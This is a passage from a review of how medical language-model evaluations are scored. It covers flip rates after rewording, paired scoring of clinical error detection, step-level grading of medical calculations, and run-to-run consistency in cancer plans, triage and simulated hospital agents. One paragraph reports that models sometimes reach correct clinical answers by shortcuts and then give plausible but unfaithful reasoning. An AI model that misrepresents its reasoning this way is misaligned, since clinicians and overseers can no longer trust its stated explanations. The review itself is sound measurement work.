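That may be right, but they don't report *a*, *b* and *c*, and other splits fit equally well. A flip rate of 19.5% is about 58 answers out of 300. If neither model switched from one wrong answer to another, Qwen2.5-7B would have lost 38 correct answers and gained 20, and GPT-4.1-Nano would have lost 41 and gained 17. The models' net losses differ by only six questions, which is small enough to be chance. It is clearer that each model changed more than twice as many answers as its fall in accuracy would require.

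Averaging over tasks hides further changes. Qwen2.5-7B's loss came almost entirely from the tweets, where its accuracy fell by 19 points, compared with a 1-point fall on the research questions and a 2-point rise on MedQA. GPT-4.1-Nano's overall accuracy stayed at 66.0% when everyday words replaced medical terms. But it fell by 2 points on the research questions and rose by 1 point on each of the other tasks, so at least four answers must have changed.

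### Scoring notes in matched pairs

A model can also be wrong to keep the same decision. For example, a model that checks clinical notes for errors should change its verdict if one sentence is edited to replace a correct diagnosis with a wrong one. A directional test checks for this expected change. Datasets built by planting errors suit this test well because many of their faulty notes have a correct counterpart.

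MEDEC, the source of the aortic stenosis example, is the best known of these datasets. Ben Abacha, Yim and colleagues (2025) made most of its texts from exam questions by writing either the right answer or a wrong one into the patient's story. The other 488 texts are real notes from hospitals in Washington State. Medical students planted errors in half of these notes, each of which had to contradict at least two other parts of the note. Errors in the dataset are of five types: diagnosis, management, treatment, drug therapy and the organism causing an infection.

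*MedErrBench* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) covers ten types of error, including mistakes about laboratory values, physiology, tissue samples, anatomy and epidemiology. Its English, Chinese and Arabic parts come from separate sources and are not translations of one another. The researchers wrote a correct and an incorrect note for each question, with help from language models, and two clinicians reviewed every note. In the English test set, the clinicians found wrong labels on 7.5% of the notes. About 60% of these were mix-ups between "management" and "treatment", which don't affect whether the note contains an error.

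Zhang and Beheshti (2026), in *Toward Better Assessment of LLMs' Performance in Clinical Error Detection*, used the exam-based part of MEDEC's test set, the English and Chinese parts of MedErrBench, and a similar Japanese dataset called MedRECT. They showed each model one note at a time and asked whether it contained an error. Afterwards they matched the notes into pairs, each with four possible outcomes:

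| Verdict on the faulty note | Verdict on the correct note | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Error | No error | Both correct |
| Error | Error | Only the faulty note judged correctly |
| No error | No error | Only the correct note judged correctly |
| No error | Error | Both wrong |

The Both-Correct Rate is the share of pairs in which the model judges both notes correctly (the top row). A model gets no credit for judging only one of the two correctly.

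The rate can never exceed the smaller of sensitivity (here, the share of faulty notes flagged) and specificity (the share of correct notes cleared). A pair counts only if the model flags one note and clears the other, so there can't be more such pairs than flagged faulty notes, or more than cleared correct notes:

$$\text{Both-Correct Rate} \le \min(\text{sensitivity},\ \text{specificity})$$

The extreme case is a model that reports an error in every note. On a balanced set it has a recall of 1 and a precision of 1/2, so

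$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \tfrac{1}{2} \times 1}{\tfrac{1}{2} + 1} = \frac{2}{3}$$

Its specificity is 0, so its Both-Correct Rate is also 0. A program could get an F1 of 0.67, which looks moderately good, without reading the notes.

Less extreme models can be just as hard to tell apart by F1. On 100 pairs, a model that flags 90 of the faulty notes and 80 of the correct ones has an F1 of 0.67 and a Both-Correct Rate of at most 20%. A model that flags 70 of the faulty notes and 30 of the correct ones has an only slightly higher F1, 0.70, but its Both-Correct Rate is at least 40%.

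That minimum follows from the four outcomes, whose shares add up to 1. Sensitivity is the share of pairs in the top two rows of the table, and specificity is the share in the first and third rows. Adding the two and subtracting 1 leaves the both-correct share minus the both-wrong share:

$$\text{Both-Correct Rate} = \text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1 + \text{share both wrong}$$

If balanced accuracy is 90%, sensitivity and specificity add up to 1.8, so the Both-Correct Rate is at least 80%. The Both-Correct Rate therefore adds the most information when a model's accuracy is mediocre, as Zhang and Beheshti also note.

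Guessing by coin toss has a sensitivity and a specificity of 50%, so it gets both notes right in 25% of pairs (0.5 × 0.5). Zhang and Beheshti use 25% as the chance level for the balanced sets. For the Japanese set, where 190 of the 295 notes contain errors, they use 22.9%, the rate for a model that guesses "error" as often as errors occur.

### Results for 15 models

Zhang and Beheshti tested 15 openly available models with 3 to 70 billion parameters (adjustable numbers). They ran each model four times on every test set, once for each combination of two prompts and two ways of generating text. The table gives percentages averaged over all test sets and runs. The UltraMedical, MedGemma and MediPhi models are built for medicine.

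| Model | Both-Correct Rate | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3-32B | 28.0 | 69.4 | 51.4 |
| UltraMedical 70B | 25.7 | 47.0 | 73.5 |
| *Coin toss* | *25.0* | *50.0* | *50.0* |
| MedGemma 27B | 23.1 | 61.2 | 56.0 |
| Llama 3.1-70B | 20.0 | 63.6 | 51.4 |
| UltraMedical 8B | 20.0 | 43.4 | 65.0 |
| Qwen 3-4B | 17.0 | 83.5 | 27.8 |
| MedGemma 4B | 15.0 | 66.5 | 38.6 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 14.6 | 70.9 | 34.5 |
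| Phi-4-mini | 12.7 | 86.1 | 18.4 |
| Qwen 3-8B | 12.1 | 56.4 | 49.4 |
| MediPhi 4B | 10.7 | 87.4 | 15.4 |
| Gemma 3-27B | 10.2 | 85.2 | 21.0 |
| Llama 3.2-3B | 10.2 | 84.1 | 17.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 7.1 | 88.8 | 10.9 |
| Gemma 3-4B | 4.6 | 94.2 | 7.2 |
| *Always reports an error* | *0.0* | *100.0* | *0.0* |

Thirteen of the 15 models scored below the coin toss. This doesn't mean that they were worse than a coin at telling faulty notes from correct ones. A coin gets 25% of pairs right but also gets 25% completely wrong. For Gemma 3-27B, sensitivity and specificity add up to 106.2%, so its Both-Correct Rate of 10.2% implies that it got only about 4% of pairs completely wrong. It did slightly better than chance on the pairs where it gave different verdicts. (The 4% is approximate, because some notes had no partner and some of the Japanese pairs share a correct note.)

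The scores were low mostly because models labeled both notes in a pair the same way. That is a serious fault in an error checker, since a program that flags nearly every note is little use to a hospital. But "below chance" makes the models sound worse at telling the notes apart than they were.

The study's Both-Correct Rate calls for similar caution. If a model's verdicts on the two notes were independent, this rate would equal sensitivity times specificity, which averages 21.9% across all models and test sets. The observed average was 15.4%, and every model was below its expected rate on every test set. The two notes differ by only one sentence, so anything else that makes a model more likely to flag one will usually make it more likely to flag the other. For a given sensitivity and specificity, a lower Both-Correct Rate also means fewer pairs with both verdicts wrong.

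F1 ranked the models very differently from Both-Correct Rate. On the MEDEC notes, the three models with the highest F1 (Gemma 3-4B, Llama 3.2-3B and Mistral 7B) had the three lowest Both-Correct Rates, between 4.5% and 5.9%. Gemma 3-4B's F1 averaged 0.68, about what a program would get on those notes by always reporting an error. On three of the four test sets, no model was in the top three on both measures. On the fourth, the English part of MedErrBench, two models were.

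Even balanced accuracy can hide a large shift in verdicts. One of the two prompts included an instruction to prefer "no error" when a note was ambiguous. With random sampling turned off, MedGemma 27B flagged 14% of the MEDEC notes under this cautious prompt and 75% under the neutral one, so at least 61% of the notes got a different verdict. Yet its balanced accuracy was 0.56 under the cautious prompt and 0.60 under the neutral one. Fewer flags are expected under the cautious prompt, so this difference is not a failed invariance test. But a hospital comparing only the balanced accuracies would not learn that the model flags about five times as many notes under the neutral prompt.

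Zhang and Beheshti also report that models lean toward flagging notes in some languages and toward not flagging them in others. Qwen 3-8B, for example, flagged 36% of the Chinese notes and 69% of the Japanese ones. Language may not be the only reason for the difference, because the test sets contain different cases and errors are more common in the Japanese set.

### Evidence that the models cited

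To find out why the models failed, Zhang and Beheshti had each model quote the suspected error before giving a verdict. For pairs in which a model reported an error in both notes, they checked whether its quotation from the faulty note overlapped with the planted error.

On the MEDEC notes it did so 69% of the time on average, compared with 12.6% for a randomly chosen sentence. The averages were 87% for the English part of MedErrBench, 70% for the Chinese part and 42% for the Japanese set. In 38% of the MEDEC pairs examined, the model quoted the relevant sentence from both notes. In the study's example, one note lists *Streptococcus pneumoniae* as the cause of an infection and the other lists the correct organism, *Haemophilus influenzae*. A model with this problem quotes the organism's name and reports an error in both notes.

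Zhang and Beheshti conclude that the models can find the relevant passage but can't judge it. Their evidence that the models can't judge it is good, but comparing the models with a random choice of sentence probably overstates how well they find it. The planted error is usually in the sentence that names the diagnosis, treatment or organism, and the prompt mentions these as places where errors occur. A model that always quoted such a sentence would score well without detecting any error, and Zhang and Beheshti accept that this may explain part of the result. A better comparison would be a program that always picks the sentence with the diagnosis or treatment.

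### Stronger models on the same notes

The study included one proprietary model, OpenAI's GPT-5 mini. On the MEDEC notes, its Both-Correct Rate was 42.3%, well above the 24.3% of the best open model. But its F1 was 0.66, slightly below that of Gemma 3-4B. Someone choosing between these two models by F1 would therefore pick Gemma 3-4B, even though it got only 5.5% of the same pairs right.

Larger models do better still, though their accuracy depends heavily on the prompt. Myles, Schrempf and Harris-Birtill (2026), in *Importance of Prompt Optimisation for Error Detection in Medical Notes*, tested GPT-5 on MEDEC's full test set, including the hospital notes. Its accuracy was 66.9% with the dataset's standard prompt. It rose to 78.5% after a model automatically reviewed mistakes on training notes and rewrote the prompt. Two doctors who had checked part of the test set for Ben Abacha and colleagues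 scored 79.6% and 71.6%.

Myles and colleagues don't report a paired score, but GPT-5's accuracy on the exam-based notes was 81.6% with the improved prompt. If it was equally accurate on the matched pairs, its Both-Correct Rate was at least 63%. The failures of the 15 open models therefore don't reflect a limit of language models in general, and models newer than GPT-5 may well do better. Those failures still matter to hospitals that run small models on their own computers to keep patients' data private.

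### Correct answers from wrong steps

Scores on medical calculations can also be too generous, because a correct final answer may come from a wrong method. MedCalc-Bench covers 55 calculators that doctors commonly use, with about 1,000 patient notes, each paired with a question such as how well the patient's kidneys are working. For calculators based on an equation, the standard scoring accepts any answer within 5% of the reference.

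Wang, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *From Scores to Steps*, describe a 57-year-old man with a blood sodium of 127 and a very high blood glucose of 527. High glucose lowers the sodium reading, so doctors correct for it. The note's question specifies this formula:

$$\text{corrected sodium} = \text{measured sodium} + 0.024 \times (\text{glucose} - 100)$$

The correct answer is 137.2. The model used 0.016 instead of 0.024, didn't subtract 100, and got 135.4. The standard scoring accepts anything from 130.4 to 144.1, so it marked 135.4 correct.

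For this patient the error might not matter, since both values are within the usual normal range of 135 to 145. But if another patient had the same sodium and a glucose of 1,000, the correct result would be 148.6, which is too high, while the model's formula would give 143.0, which is normal. That answer would still be within the 5% tolerance, even though a doctor might treat the two results differently.

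Wang and colleagues scored four steps of each calculation: the formula, the values taken from the note, the arithmetic and the final answer. A case counts as correct only if every step is correct. Under this scoring, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 62.7% to 43.6%.

The sodium example shows that final-answer scoring can miss a wrong formula, but the 19-point fall doesn't measure how often this happens. Besides adding step checks, Wang and colleagues removed 108 faulty cases and replaced the 5% tolerance with a much stricter one, as little as 0.005 for answers with two decimal places. They don't report how much each change contributed to the fall. It is also unclear how strictly they applied the new tolerance, because the printed instructions for the grading model allow reasonable rounding.

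Final-answer scoring can also mark correct answers wrong. In *MedCalc-Bench Doesn't Measure What You Think*, Krohn-Grimberghe (2026) checked the code behind all 55 calculators and found more than 20 errors, some of which had produced wrong reference answers. In one calculator, "liver disease" was misspelled, so no patient got the points for it, and a model that correctly added them would be marked wrong.

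Krohn-Grimberghe also gave models the formula along with the question, since doctors look formulas up too. This raised GLM-4.6V's accuracy from 51.9% to 81.5%. With search and other tools, GPT-5.2 solved 140 of the 198 cases that GLM-4.6V still got wrong with the formula and some extra guidance. Krohn-Grimberghe attributes 19 of the remaining 58 failures to faulty references or scoring and considers 10 ambiguous. He estimates that GPT-5.2 would reach 95% to 97% on the whole set, assuming it also solves every case that GLM-4.6V solved. GPT-4o's scores are therefore a poor guide to what current models can do with the right tools.

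Scoring each step is still useful with stronger systems because it locates the remaining errors. When Wang and colleagues gave Llama 3.1-8B the formulas and had it run its calculations as code, formula errors fell from 757 to 170 and arithmetic errors from 426 to 74. Wrong values taken from the note fell only from 301 to 237. *Tool-Augmented Large Language Models for Reliable Medical Calculation from Patient Notes* (2026) reports a similar pattern for a system that writes its own calculation tools. Of its remaining errors, 80 came from reading the note and 66 from the tool. Errors in reading the note were the main problem for scores such as the Wells score for a blood clot in the lung, which require judging the patient's symptoms and history before adding up the points.

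Calculations are relatively easy to score this way because each has a published formula, but the reasoning behind a diagnosis is harder to check. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026) scored how faithfully six models' stated reasoning reflected what produced their clinical answers. The average score was 0.21 for correct answers and 0.40 for incorrect ones. The paper attributes this difference to models sometimes reaching the right answer by a shortcut and then justifying it in plausible clinical language.

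## How can a changed decision be told from chance or a changed meaning?

When a model gives a patient different advice after a rewording, the cause may be chance or a change in meaning. Most chatbots choose their words partly at random, so the advice might also have changed if the patient had sent the original message twice. Or the rewording may have altered the facts, in which case different advice could be correct. The change counts against the model only when the researcher can rule out both explanations.

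### How often a model disagrees with itself

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it gives every possible next token a probability, and the program draws one. Raising a setting called temperature makes less probable tokens more likely to be drawn, while at zero the program always takes the most probable token. One different word early in an answer can change the final recommendation.

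Suppose a model recommends a specialist referral for a certain patient with probability 0.9. Two runs on the identical message disagree if one recommends the referral and the other doesn't, which can happen in either order:

$$2 \times 0.9 \times 0.1 = 0.18$$

A researcher who compares one answer to the original message with one answer to a reworded message would therefore record a flip 18% of the time, even if the rewording had no effect. If the model answers yes with probability *p*, the flip rate is 2*p*(1 − *p*), which is highest (50%) when yes and no are equally likely.

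Running each version three times and taking the majority answer reduces disagreement due to chance. If a single run recommends referral with probability 0.9, the majority answer is referral with probability 0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1, or 0.972. Two majority answers then differ in 2 × 0.972 × 0.028, or about 5%, of comparisons.

| Probability of recommending referral | Two single runs disagree | Two majorities of three disagree | Five runs are not all the same |
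|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 2% | 0.1% | 5% |
| 0.9 | 18% | 5% | 41% |
| 0.7 | 42% | 34% | 83% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 50% | 94% |

Majority voting helps little when the model's answers are almost evenly split. It also hides how much the answers vary, which matters because a patient normally asks once and gets a single answer.

The last column shows why results from different studies can be hard to compare. Many researchers report the share of cases in which all runs agreed, and that share falls as the number of runs rises. If a model gives the more common of two answers with a probability of 0.9, the same model's answers differ at least once in 27% of cases with three runs, 41% with five and 65% with ten. The rate at which two runs disagree doesn't depend on the number of runs.

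Setting the temperature to zero doesn't always remove the noise. In *Same Patient, Different Order*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) sent two small models the same clinical prompts 20 times each at temperature zero. When the computer handled one request at a time, the 20 answers were identical in all 12 set-ups. When it was handling other requests too, four of the 12 set-ups produced more than one answer. A busy server, as a hospital's would normally be, processes requests in batches, which changes the order of the arithmetic and therefore the rounding. Those tiny differences can change which of two nearly equally likely tokens the model picks. In this test, only the wording of the answers changed.

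### The repeated-input baseline

To account for chance, the researcher repeats the identical input, counts how often the decision changes, and compares that baseline with the flip rate after rewording. In the GPT-4o example from Satla and Nagaraj, the flip rate was 22% when the answer options were relabelled, compared with a baseline of 8%.

It is best to repeat the reworded message as well. Let *p* be the probability of a referral after the original message and *q* the probability after the reworded one. One answer to each version will disagree with probability *p*(1 − *q*) + *q*(1 − *p*). Subtracting the average of the two baselines leaves a simple result:

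$$p(1-q) + q(1-p) - \frac{2p(1-p) + 2q(1-q)}{2} = (p-q)^2$$

If the rewording lowers the probability from 0.9 to 0.6, the flip rate is 42% and the baselines are 18% and 48%. The excess over the baselines' average of 33% is 9 percentage points, or 0.09, which is the square of the 0.3 drop in probability. A small excess can therefore reflect a large shift in how the model treats a patient. The excess is zero only if the rewording did not change the probability.

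A baseline measured by repeating only the original message can mislead. If the rewording raises the probability from 0.9 to 1, the flip rate is 10%, well below the original's baseline of 18%. A researcher comparing the two rates would see no sign of an effect, even though one patient in ten now gets different advice.

Many studies report no baseline. *Prompt-Induced Output Variability and Structured-Output Integrity in Local Open Large Language Models* (Harada, 2026) tested three open models on six invented emergency cases that unfolded in three steps. The study varied the instructions in 20 ways, such as making them more polite or more concise. By the last step, the model's top-ranked action differed from its choice under neutral instructions in 25% to 58% of comparisons, depending on the model and on an extra layer of instructions.

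The temperature was 0.2, so some of these switches are probably noise. Harada ran the whole test three times but doesn't report how often the action changed under the neutral instructions alone. Some variants also stressed urgency or the need to avoid missing a severe illness, which could be good reasons to act differently. The list of eight actions included oxygen and antibiotics. A patient with severe pneumonia may need both, so a change in which one ranks first might not change the care.

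Harada's results also show that whether a decision counts as flipped can depend on which output the researcher reads. The models output a probability for each action and, separately, a top action. By the last step, Gemma 3 12B's stated top action matched its highest-probability action only about 39% of the time, so the two outputs could give different flip rates.

### Consistency on exam questions and undiagnosed diseases

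*A statistical framework for evaluating the repeatability and reproducibility* of language models (Shyr, Ren and colleagues, 2025) takes two definitions from draft guidance by the US Food and Drug Administration. Repeatability, or run-to-run consistency, is agreement between runs under identical conditions. Reproducibility is agreement under different conditions that the tester chose beforehand. Here the conditions were five prompts, each asking for a different style of diagnostic reasoning.

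The team used 518 exam questions and 90 cases from the Undiagnosed Diseases Network, a US programme for patients whose illness earlier specialists had failed to identify. They ran GPT-4, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.2-1B 100 times on every case with every prompt, which produced 912,000 answers. The researchers computed one embedding **e** for each whole answer, and the repeatability score is the average similarity of all pairs among the *R* runs, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1:

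$$\text{semantic repeatability} = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{2}{R(R-1)} \sum_{r<s} \cos(\mathbf{e}_r, \mathbf{e}_s)\right)$$

A separate score measures how much the model concentrated its probability on a few tokens at each step. The score is high when one token gets nearly all the probability at every step.

The choice of prompt affected the scores less for the undiagnosed diseases than for the exam questions. Shyr and colleagues suggest that a model's responses can vary less on complex cases, or that the model uses generic reasoning when a case is unlike anything in its training data. With four of the five prompts, GPT-4's right and wrong diagnoses on the exam questions did not differ significantly in repeatability. With the fifth, which asked for intuitive reasoning, the token-level score was higher for right diagnoses.

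This is useful evidence that consistency and accuracy are separate, but it has two weaknesses. First, the right and wrong labels came from physicians' review of GPT-4's answers in an earlier study, not from the 100 new runs. Second, the main score measures the similarity of whole texts, and two long explanations that discuss the same symptoms but end with different diagnoses could still have similar embeddings. The study therefore doesn't establish how often the diagnosis changed. Llama 3.2-1B, by far the smallest of the three models, had the highest semantic reproducibility, but a model could achieve this by giving much the same generic answer every time.

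### Consistency in cancer treatment plans

Cancer specialists have compared the answers more directly. They usually judge them against the decisions of a tumour board, a meeting at which surgeons, oncologists and other specialists agree on a patient's treatment. In *Accuracy and Reproducibility of ChatGPT Responses to Breast Cancer Tumor Board Patients*, Liao, Li and colleagues (2025) had different users enter the same 362 breast cancer cases into ChatGPT-4 three times. The three responses were entirely consistent for only 32% of patients.

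The team also counted differences in formatting, so that figure doesn't mean that 68% of patients got different treatment advice. But some differences clearly mattered. OncoDaily (2025) quotes examples from study co-author Nancy Lin. For a 43-year-old woman whose cancer had spread to her bones, ChatGPT recommended a CDK4/6 inhibitor, a standard drug for her type of cancer, in only one of the three entries. It also recommended drugs to protect her bones in only one.

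A newer model did little better on a measure closer to the clinical decision. Asoglu, Kose and colleagues (2026), in *Feasibility and Concordance of a Large Language Model (ChatGPT-5)*, entered 242 gynaecological cancer cases into ChatGPT-5 three times on the same day, in separate conversations. The core recommendation was the same all three times in 90 cases (37.2%). If three answers are not all the same, at least two of the three pairs differ, so on average two queries about the same patient gave different recommendations at least 42% of the time.

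In the 152 inconsistent cases, the differences most often concerned the choice of drug treatment (33.6%), surgery (23.0%) and genetic testing (15.8%). Consistency was lower for advanced cancers (28.9%) than for early ones (42.8%).

Full agreement is a demanding standard because a treatment plan has many parts. If a plan had six independent parts and each stayed the same across three runs in 85% of cases, the whole plan would stay the same in only 38% (0.85⁶). The average similarity rating was 4.06 out of 5, so many changes were probably partial. But a change in one part, such as whether to operate, can matter greatly to the patient.

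The average quality scores barely reflected this. Two oncologists who didn't know the source of each plan scored ChatGPT-5's plans at about 89 or 90 out of 100 and the tumour board's at about 93 or 94.

Konzmann, Henkel and colleagues (2026), in *Applications of large language models in tumor boards*, reviewed 31 studies and found that only nine had tested repeated identical queries. Only three fully reported settings such as temperature. The review contrasts the 32% from Liao and colleagues with 100% consistency for Claude 3.5 Sonnet on head and neck cancers. The two studies covered different cancers and may not have defined consistency the same way, so the gap doesn't show that one model is three times as stable as the other.

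Physicians' ratings varied more than models' ratings in *Preventive Care Recommendations by Large Language Models* (2026). The median standard deviation was 0.77 to 1.39 for physicians and 0.40 to 0.55 for models, depending on the scenario. But the physician figures reflect disagreement between different physicians, whereas a model that changes its answer when a question is repeated is more like one physician giving two answers about the same patient on the same day.

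### Stable answers that are wrong

A changed decision is easier to identify in triage because each answer is a single level of urgency. In *ALLMTS*, Janiszewski, Stopa and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-5.2 ten times on 50 short notes like those nurses write during telephone calls. The model had to choose one of five urgency levels, and the correct level came from the nurses' guidelines.

GPT-5.2 gave the correct level in all ten runs for 28 notes, in some runs for ten, and in none for 12. Its answer changed at least once for exactly 20% of the 50 notes. Those are the ten with mixed results, so the model must have given the same wrong level in every run for each of the 12 it never got right. Neither repeating the runs nor taking a majority vote would reveal these errors. The model's most common mistake was rating a case as too urgent.

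The 20% also covers ten runs. The study's agreement statistic implies that two random runs disagreed on fewer than 9% of the notes. The model's answers were far more stable here than in the cancer plans, as one would expect when it picks from five options instead of writing a plan.

Accuracy can also rise while consistency falls. When the researchers let GPT-5.2 search the web, its average accuracy rose from 65.8% to 70.6%, but the share of notes on which its answer changed also rose, from 20% to 26%. Accuracy and consistency both improved when the model only had to answer the guidelines' questions about each note and a fixed rule turned its answers into a level of urgency. This system was right in all ten runs for 47 of the notes and changed its answer on three. Its developers acknowledge that they tested it on notes written for the same guidelines.

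### Orders that change between runs

Some models now act as agents that look up records and place orders themselves. Bellibatlu and colleagues ran each of 50 tasks five times in MedAgentBench, a simulated hospital record system. They used Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B in a compressed form that runs on an ordinary graphics card. For each task, they compared the agent's orders across the five runs, as well as whether it passed.

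At a temperature of 0.7, Llama placed an order at least once in 43 of the tasks, and in all 43 the orders differed between runs. In 26 of these tasks, it placed an order in some runs and none in others. In 28, the clinical content changed, such as the test, recorded value or dose. Llama's orders differed in 78% of pairs of runs, compared with 29% for Qwen at the same temperature. Near temperature zero, the orders differed in 33% of pairs for Llama and 8% for Qwen.

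Some of these differences are technical. The agents sometimes sent an order to an address that the record system would reject, but the benchmark returned a success message. A patient could still miss a test because of such an error.

In 22 of Llama's 43 tasks, the orders differed across the five runs but the benchmark's verdict stayed the same. That verdict was nearly always a fail, so the pass rate didn't show that the agent failed in different ways. Neither model passed a task every time while changing what it ordered. The study therefore shows that weak agents fail in different ways from run to run, but not whether stronger agents also vary their orders on tasks they consistently pass.

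Averages over a whole test set also vary between identical runs. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) tests how well models support clinical claims with exact quotations. In three identical rounds, GPT-5.4 mini scored 60.3, 68.8 and 66.7 on one of the study's measures, and the larger GPT-5.4 scored 75.6, 81.3 and 78.5. If a researcher had reworded the questions before the second round, either rise might have looked like an effect of the new wording.

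### Did the rewrite keep its meaning?

Repeating the same input can't show whether a perturbation changed the facts. In *Embeddings to Diagnosis*, Vijayaraj (2025) edited clinical notes in four ways: hiding symptoms, reversing them ("has chest pain" becomes "no chest pain"), replacing terms with synonyms, and changing numbers by 5% to 15%. In his illustration, hiding the words "chest pain" changes the diagnosis from acid reflux to an irregular heartbeat. He calls such changes diagnostic fragility.

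Of the four edits, only the synonyms should leave the diagnosis unchanged. A doctor who learns that a patient has no chest pain may well reach a different conclusion. Even a 5% change in a number can matter, since it can raise a temperature from 37.5 °C to 39.4 °C. Vijayaraj states that he didn't intend the edits to preserve meaning, so his results show how models react to lost or altered information and can't serve as an invariance test.

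Alkaeed and colleagues made the most thorough attempt to separate the two. They took 200 multiple-choice questions, half from MedQA and half from a set called DiagnosisQA, and had GPT-4o mini rewrite each one in ten ways:

- spelling out abbreviations
- introducing abbreviations
- replacing clinical terms with everyday words
- replacing everyday words with clinical terms
- reordering the sentence
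- switching between active and passive voice
- rephrasing the final question
- changing the style of documentation
- changing the format
- trimming redundant words

The instructions prohibited changing numbers, negations, timing, side of the body, severity or drugs. The answer options and their order stayed the same.

Three smaller models then checked each rewrite for entailment, which means that if one text is true, the other must be too. They checked in both directions because a one-way check misses lost detail. For example, "the patient has severe chest pain" entails "the patient has chest pain", but the reverse doesn't hold, so the pair fails. A rewrite passed a model's check if the model gave entailment a probability of at least 0.85 in both directions and gave contradiction a low probability. Rewrites that passed at least two of the three models' checks stayed in the set.

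GPT-5.2 and a medical model, MedLLaMA3, judged the surviving rewrites. A clinician reviewed the same rewrites without seeing the judges' verdicts, and later rechecked the ones the judges had rejected.

| Step | Rewrites remaining |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini writes ten versions of 200 questions | 2,000 |
| At least two of three models find entailment both ways | 1,776 |
| The two model judges reject 23 | 1,753 |
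| The clinician reinstates 8 of those 23 | 1,761 |

The checks removed 239 rewrites, or 12%. If all of them had changed the meaning and models had correctly changed their answers, leaving them in could have raised the flip rate by as much as 12 percentage points, which is as large as many of the flip rates the team reported.

The clinician accepted 99% of the rewrites that passed the entailment check, which is good evidence that few bad ones remained. But there was only one clinician, who didn't review the 224 rewrites that the entailment models discarded. Some of those may have been faithful to the original but worded very differently, and if so, the final set is easier than it should be. The model judges were also not a fully separate check, because the team used their verdicts to choose the 0.85 threshold. Physicians can also make their own recommendations for the altered cases, as in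 *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026).

### Three measures of stability

Alkaeed and colleagues tested 16 open models, some general and some medical, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. They took the letter from A to E with the highest probability as each model's answer, rather than letting the model write one. This method should always give the same answer for the same input, so the repeated-input baseline is essentially zero and sampling can't explain the flips.

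In the formulas below, *d*₀ is the original question and *d*₁ to *d*ₖ are its accepted rewrites. *A* is the model's answer, *C* is the probability the model assigned to that answer, and *s* is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if not.

Meaning-preserving variation sensitivity (MVS) is the share of rewrites that change the answer, or in other words a flip rate:

$$\text{MVS} = \frac{1}{k} \sum_{i=1}^{k} \mathbf{1}\big[A(d_i) \neq A(d_0)\big]$$

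Confidence variation is the average change in the model's confidence, whether or not the answer changes:

$$\Delta C = \frac{1}{k} \sum_{i=1}^{k} \big|C(d_i) - C(d_0)\big|$$

Worst-case instability (WCI) is 1 if the model is correct on some versions of a question and wrong on others, and 0 otherwise:

$$\text{WCI} = \max_{0 \le i \le k} s(d_i) - \min_{0 \le i \le k} s(d_i)$$

MVS, averaged over the questions in each dataset, ranged from 7% to 17%, and WCI ranged from 15% to 37%. On DiagnosisQA, for example, Llama 3.1-8B changed 7% of its answers, but it switched between right and wrong on 20% of the questions.

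The two results are consistent because MVS averages over rewrites, while a single rewrite that changes the answer sets a question's WCI to 1. Each question had about nine accepted rewrites. Suppose 70 of 100 questions never change and the other 30 change on three of their nine rewrites. Then 90 of 900 answers change, which is 10%, but 30% of the questions are unstable.

The flips also seem to cluster on certain questions. If each of nine rewrites had an independent 10% chance of changing the answer, 61% of questions would change at least once (1 − 0.9⁹). WCI was always well below that, partly because it doesn't count switches from one wrong answer to another. But MVS also varied widely between questions, with a standard deviation larger than its average.

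The more important measure depends on how the model is used. A patient who writes one message faces roughly the average risk, but a hospital where dozens of doctors describe similar cases in their own words will eventually encounter a wording that makes the model fail.

WCI is also more vulnerable to bad rewrites than MVS is. If 1% of the accepted rewrites had changed the meaning without anyone noticing, they could add at most one point to MVS, but they could make up to 9% of the questions count as unstable.

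Low instability doesn't mean that a model is good. On MedQA, Qwen2.5-1.5B had the lowest WCI, 15%, but it answered only 29% of the original questions correctly, not far above the 20% expected from guessing. It therefore had few correct answers to lose. Qwen3-8B-Biomedical had both the highest accuracy, 72%, and the highest WCI, 37%.

Rephrasing the final question and replacing clinical terms with everyday words were among the most disruptive rewrites. Abbreviations and changes of voice had less effect. Medical training did not consistently affect stability.

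Compression explains some of the instability. The team compressed the models to 4-bit precision to save memory, then repeated the test on eight of them at full precision. Llama 3.1-8B's WCI on DiagnosisQA was 20% when compressed and 12% at full precision, but most models changed less, and a few were slightly more stable when compressed. None of the models could reason before answering, and all were far smaller than the leading commercial ones, so the percentages shouldn't be applied to current chatbots.

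### Confidence as a warning sign

Alkaeed and colleagues found only a weak relation between how often a model changed its answers and how much its confidence moved. Confidence typically moved by only 4 to 9 percentage points, even in models that often changed their answers. A hospital therefore may not be able to use a model's confidence to identify fragile answers and send them to a doctor.

High confidence did not guarantee accurate or stable answers either. On MedQA, Qwen2.5-3B averaged 90% confidence but got only 40% of the original questions right and changed 17% of its answers after rewording, as many as any model in the study. Llama 3.1-8B averaged 62% confidence but got 66% right and changed 12% of its answers.

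These comparisons are between models, so confidence could still be useful within one model. When a model gives two options almost equal probability, a tiny change in the input can reverse their order, so these answers should flip more often than those where one option is much more probable. Alkaeed and colleagues don't report separate flip rates for high-confidence and low-confidence answers, which would be more useful to a hospital deciding which answers a doctor should check.

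## Do recommendations shift when only the description of the patient changes?

The most careful rewording test so far used exam questions, each with one best answer. Real patients' messages also carry signs of who is writing, such as gender, anxiety or poor spelling, and most of these shouldn't affect whether the patient needs a doctor. A group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) tested whether such signs change models' recommendations in three studies, all using the questions MANAGE, VISIT and RESOURCE. The studies share a lead author and draw on the same collections of patient messages, so they don't confirm each other as independent studies would.

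### Typos, capital letters and dramatic language

In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina and colleagues started with 61 cancer cases written by GPT-4, each with a question from the patient, and 147 health questions posted on Reddit. They altered each message in nine ways. They used Llama-3-8B to swap the patient's gender, remove all signs of it, or make the tone more uncertain or more colourful, and they made the other five changes with simple rules. In one case, a melanoma patient asks about a rash on her arms and legs. The uncertain version adds "I think" and "I'm not sure", and the colourful one begins with "Oh god".

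GPT-4, two sizes of Llama 3 and Palmyra-Med answered each version three times at a temperature of 0.7. The researchers also measured how often the advice changed when they repeated the original message, and subtracted this baseline from each flip rate. The table shows the differences in percentage points, averaged over the four models.

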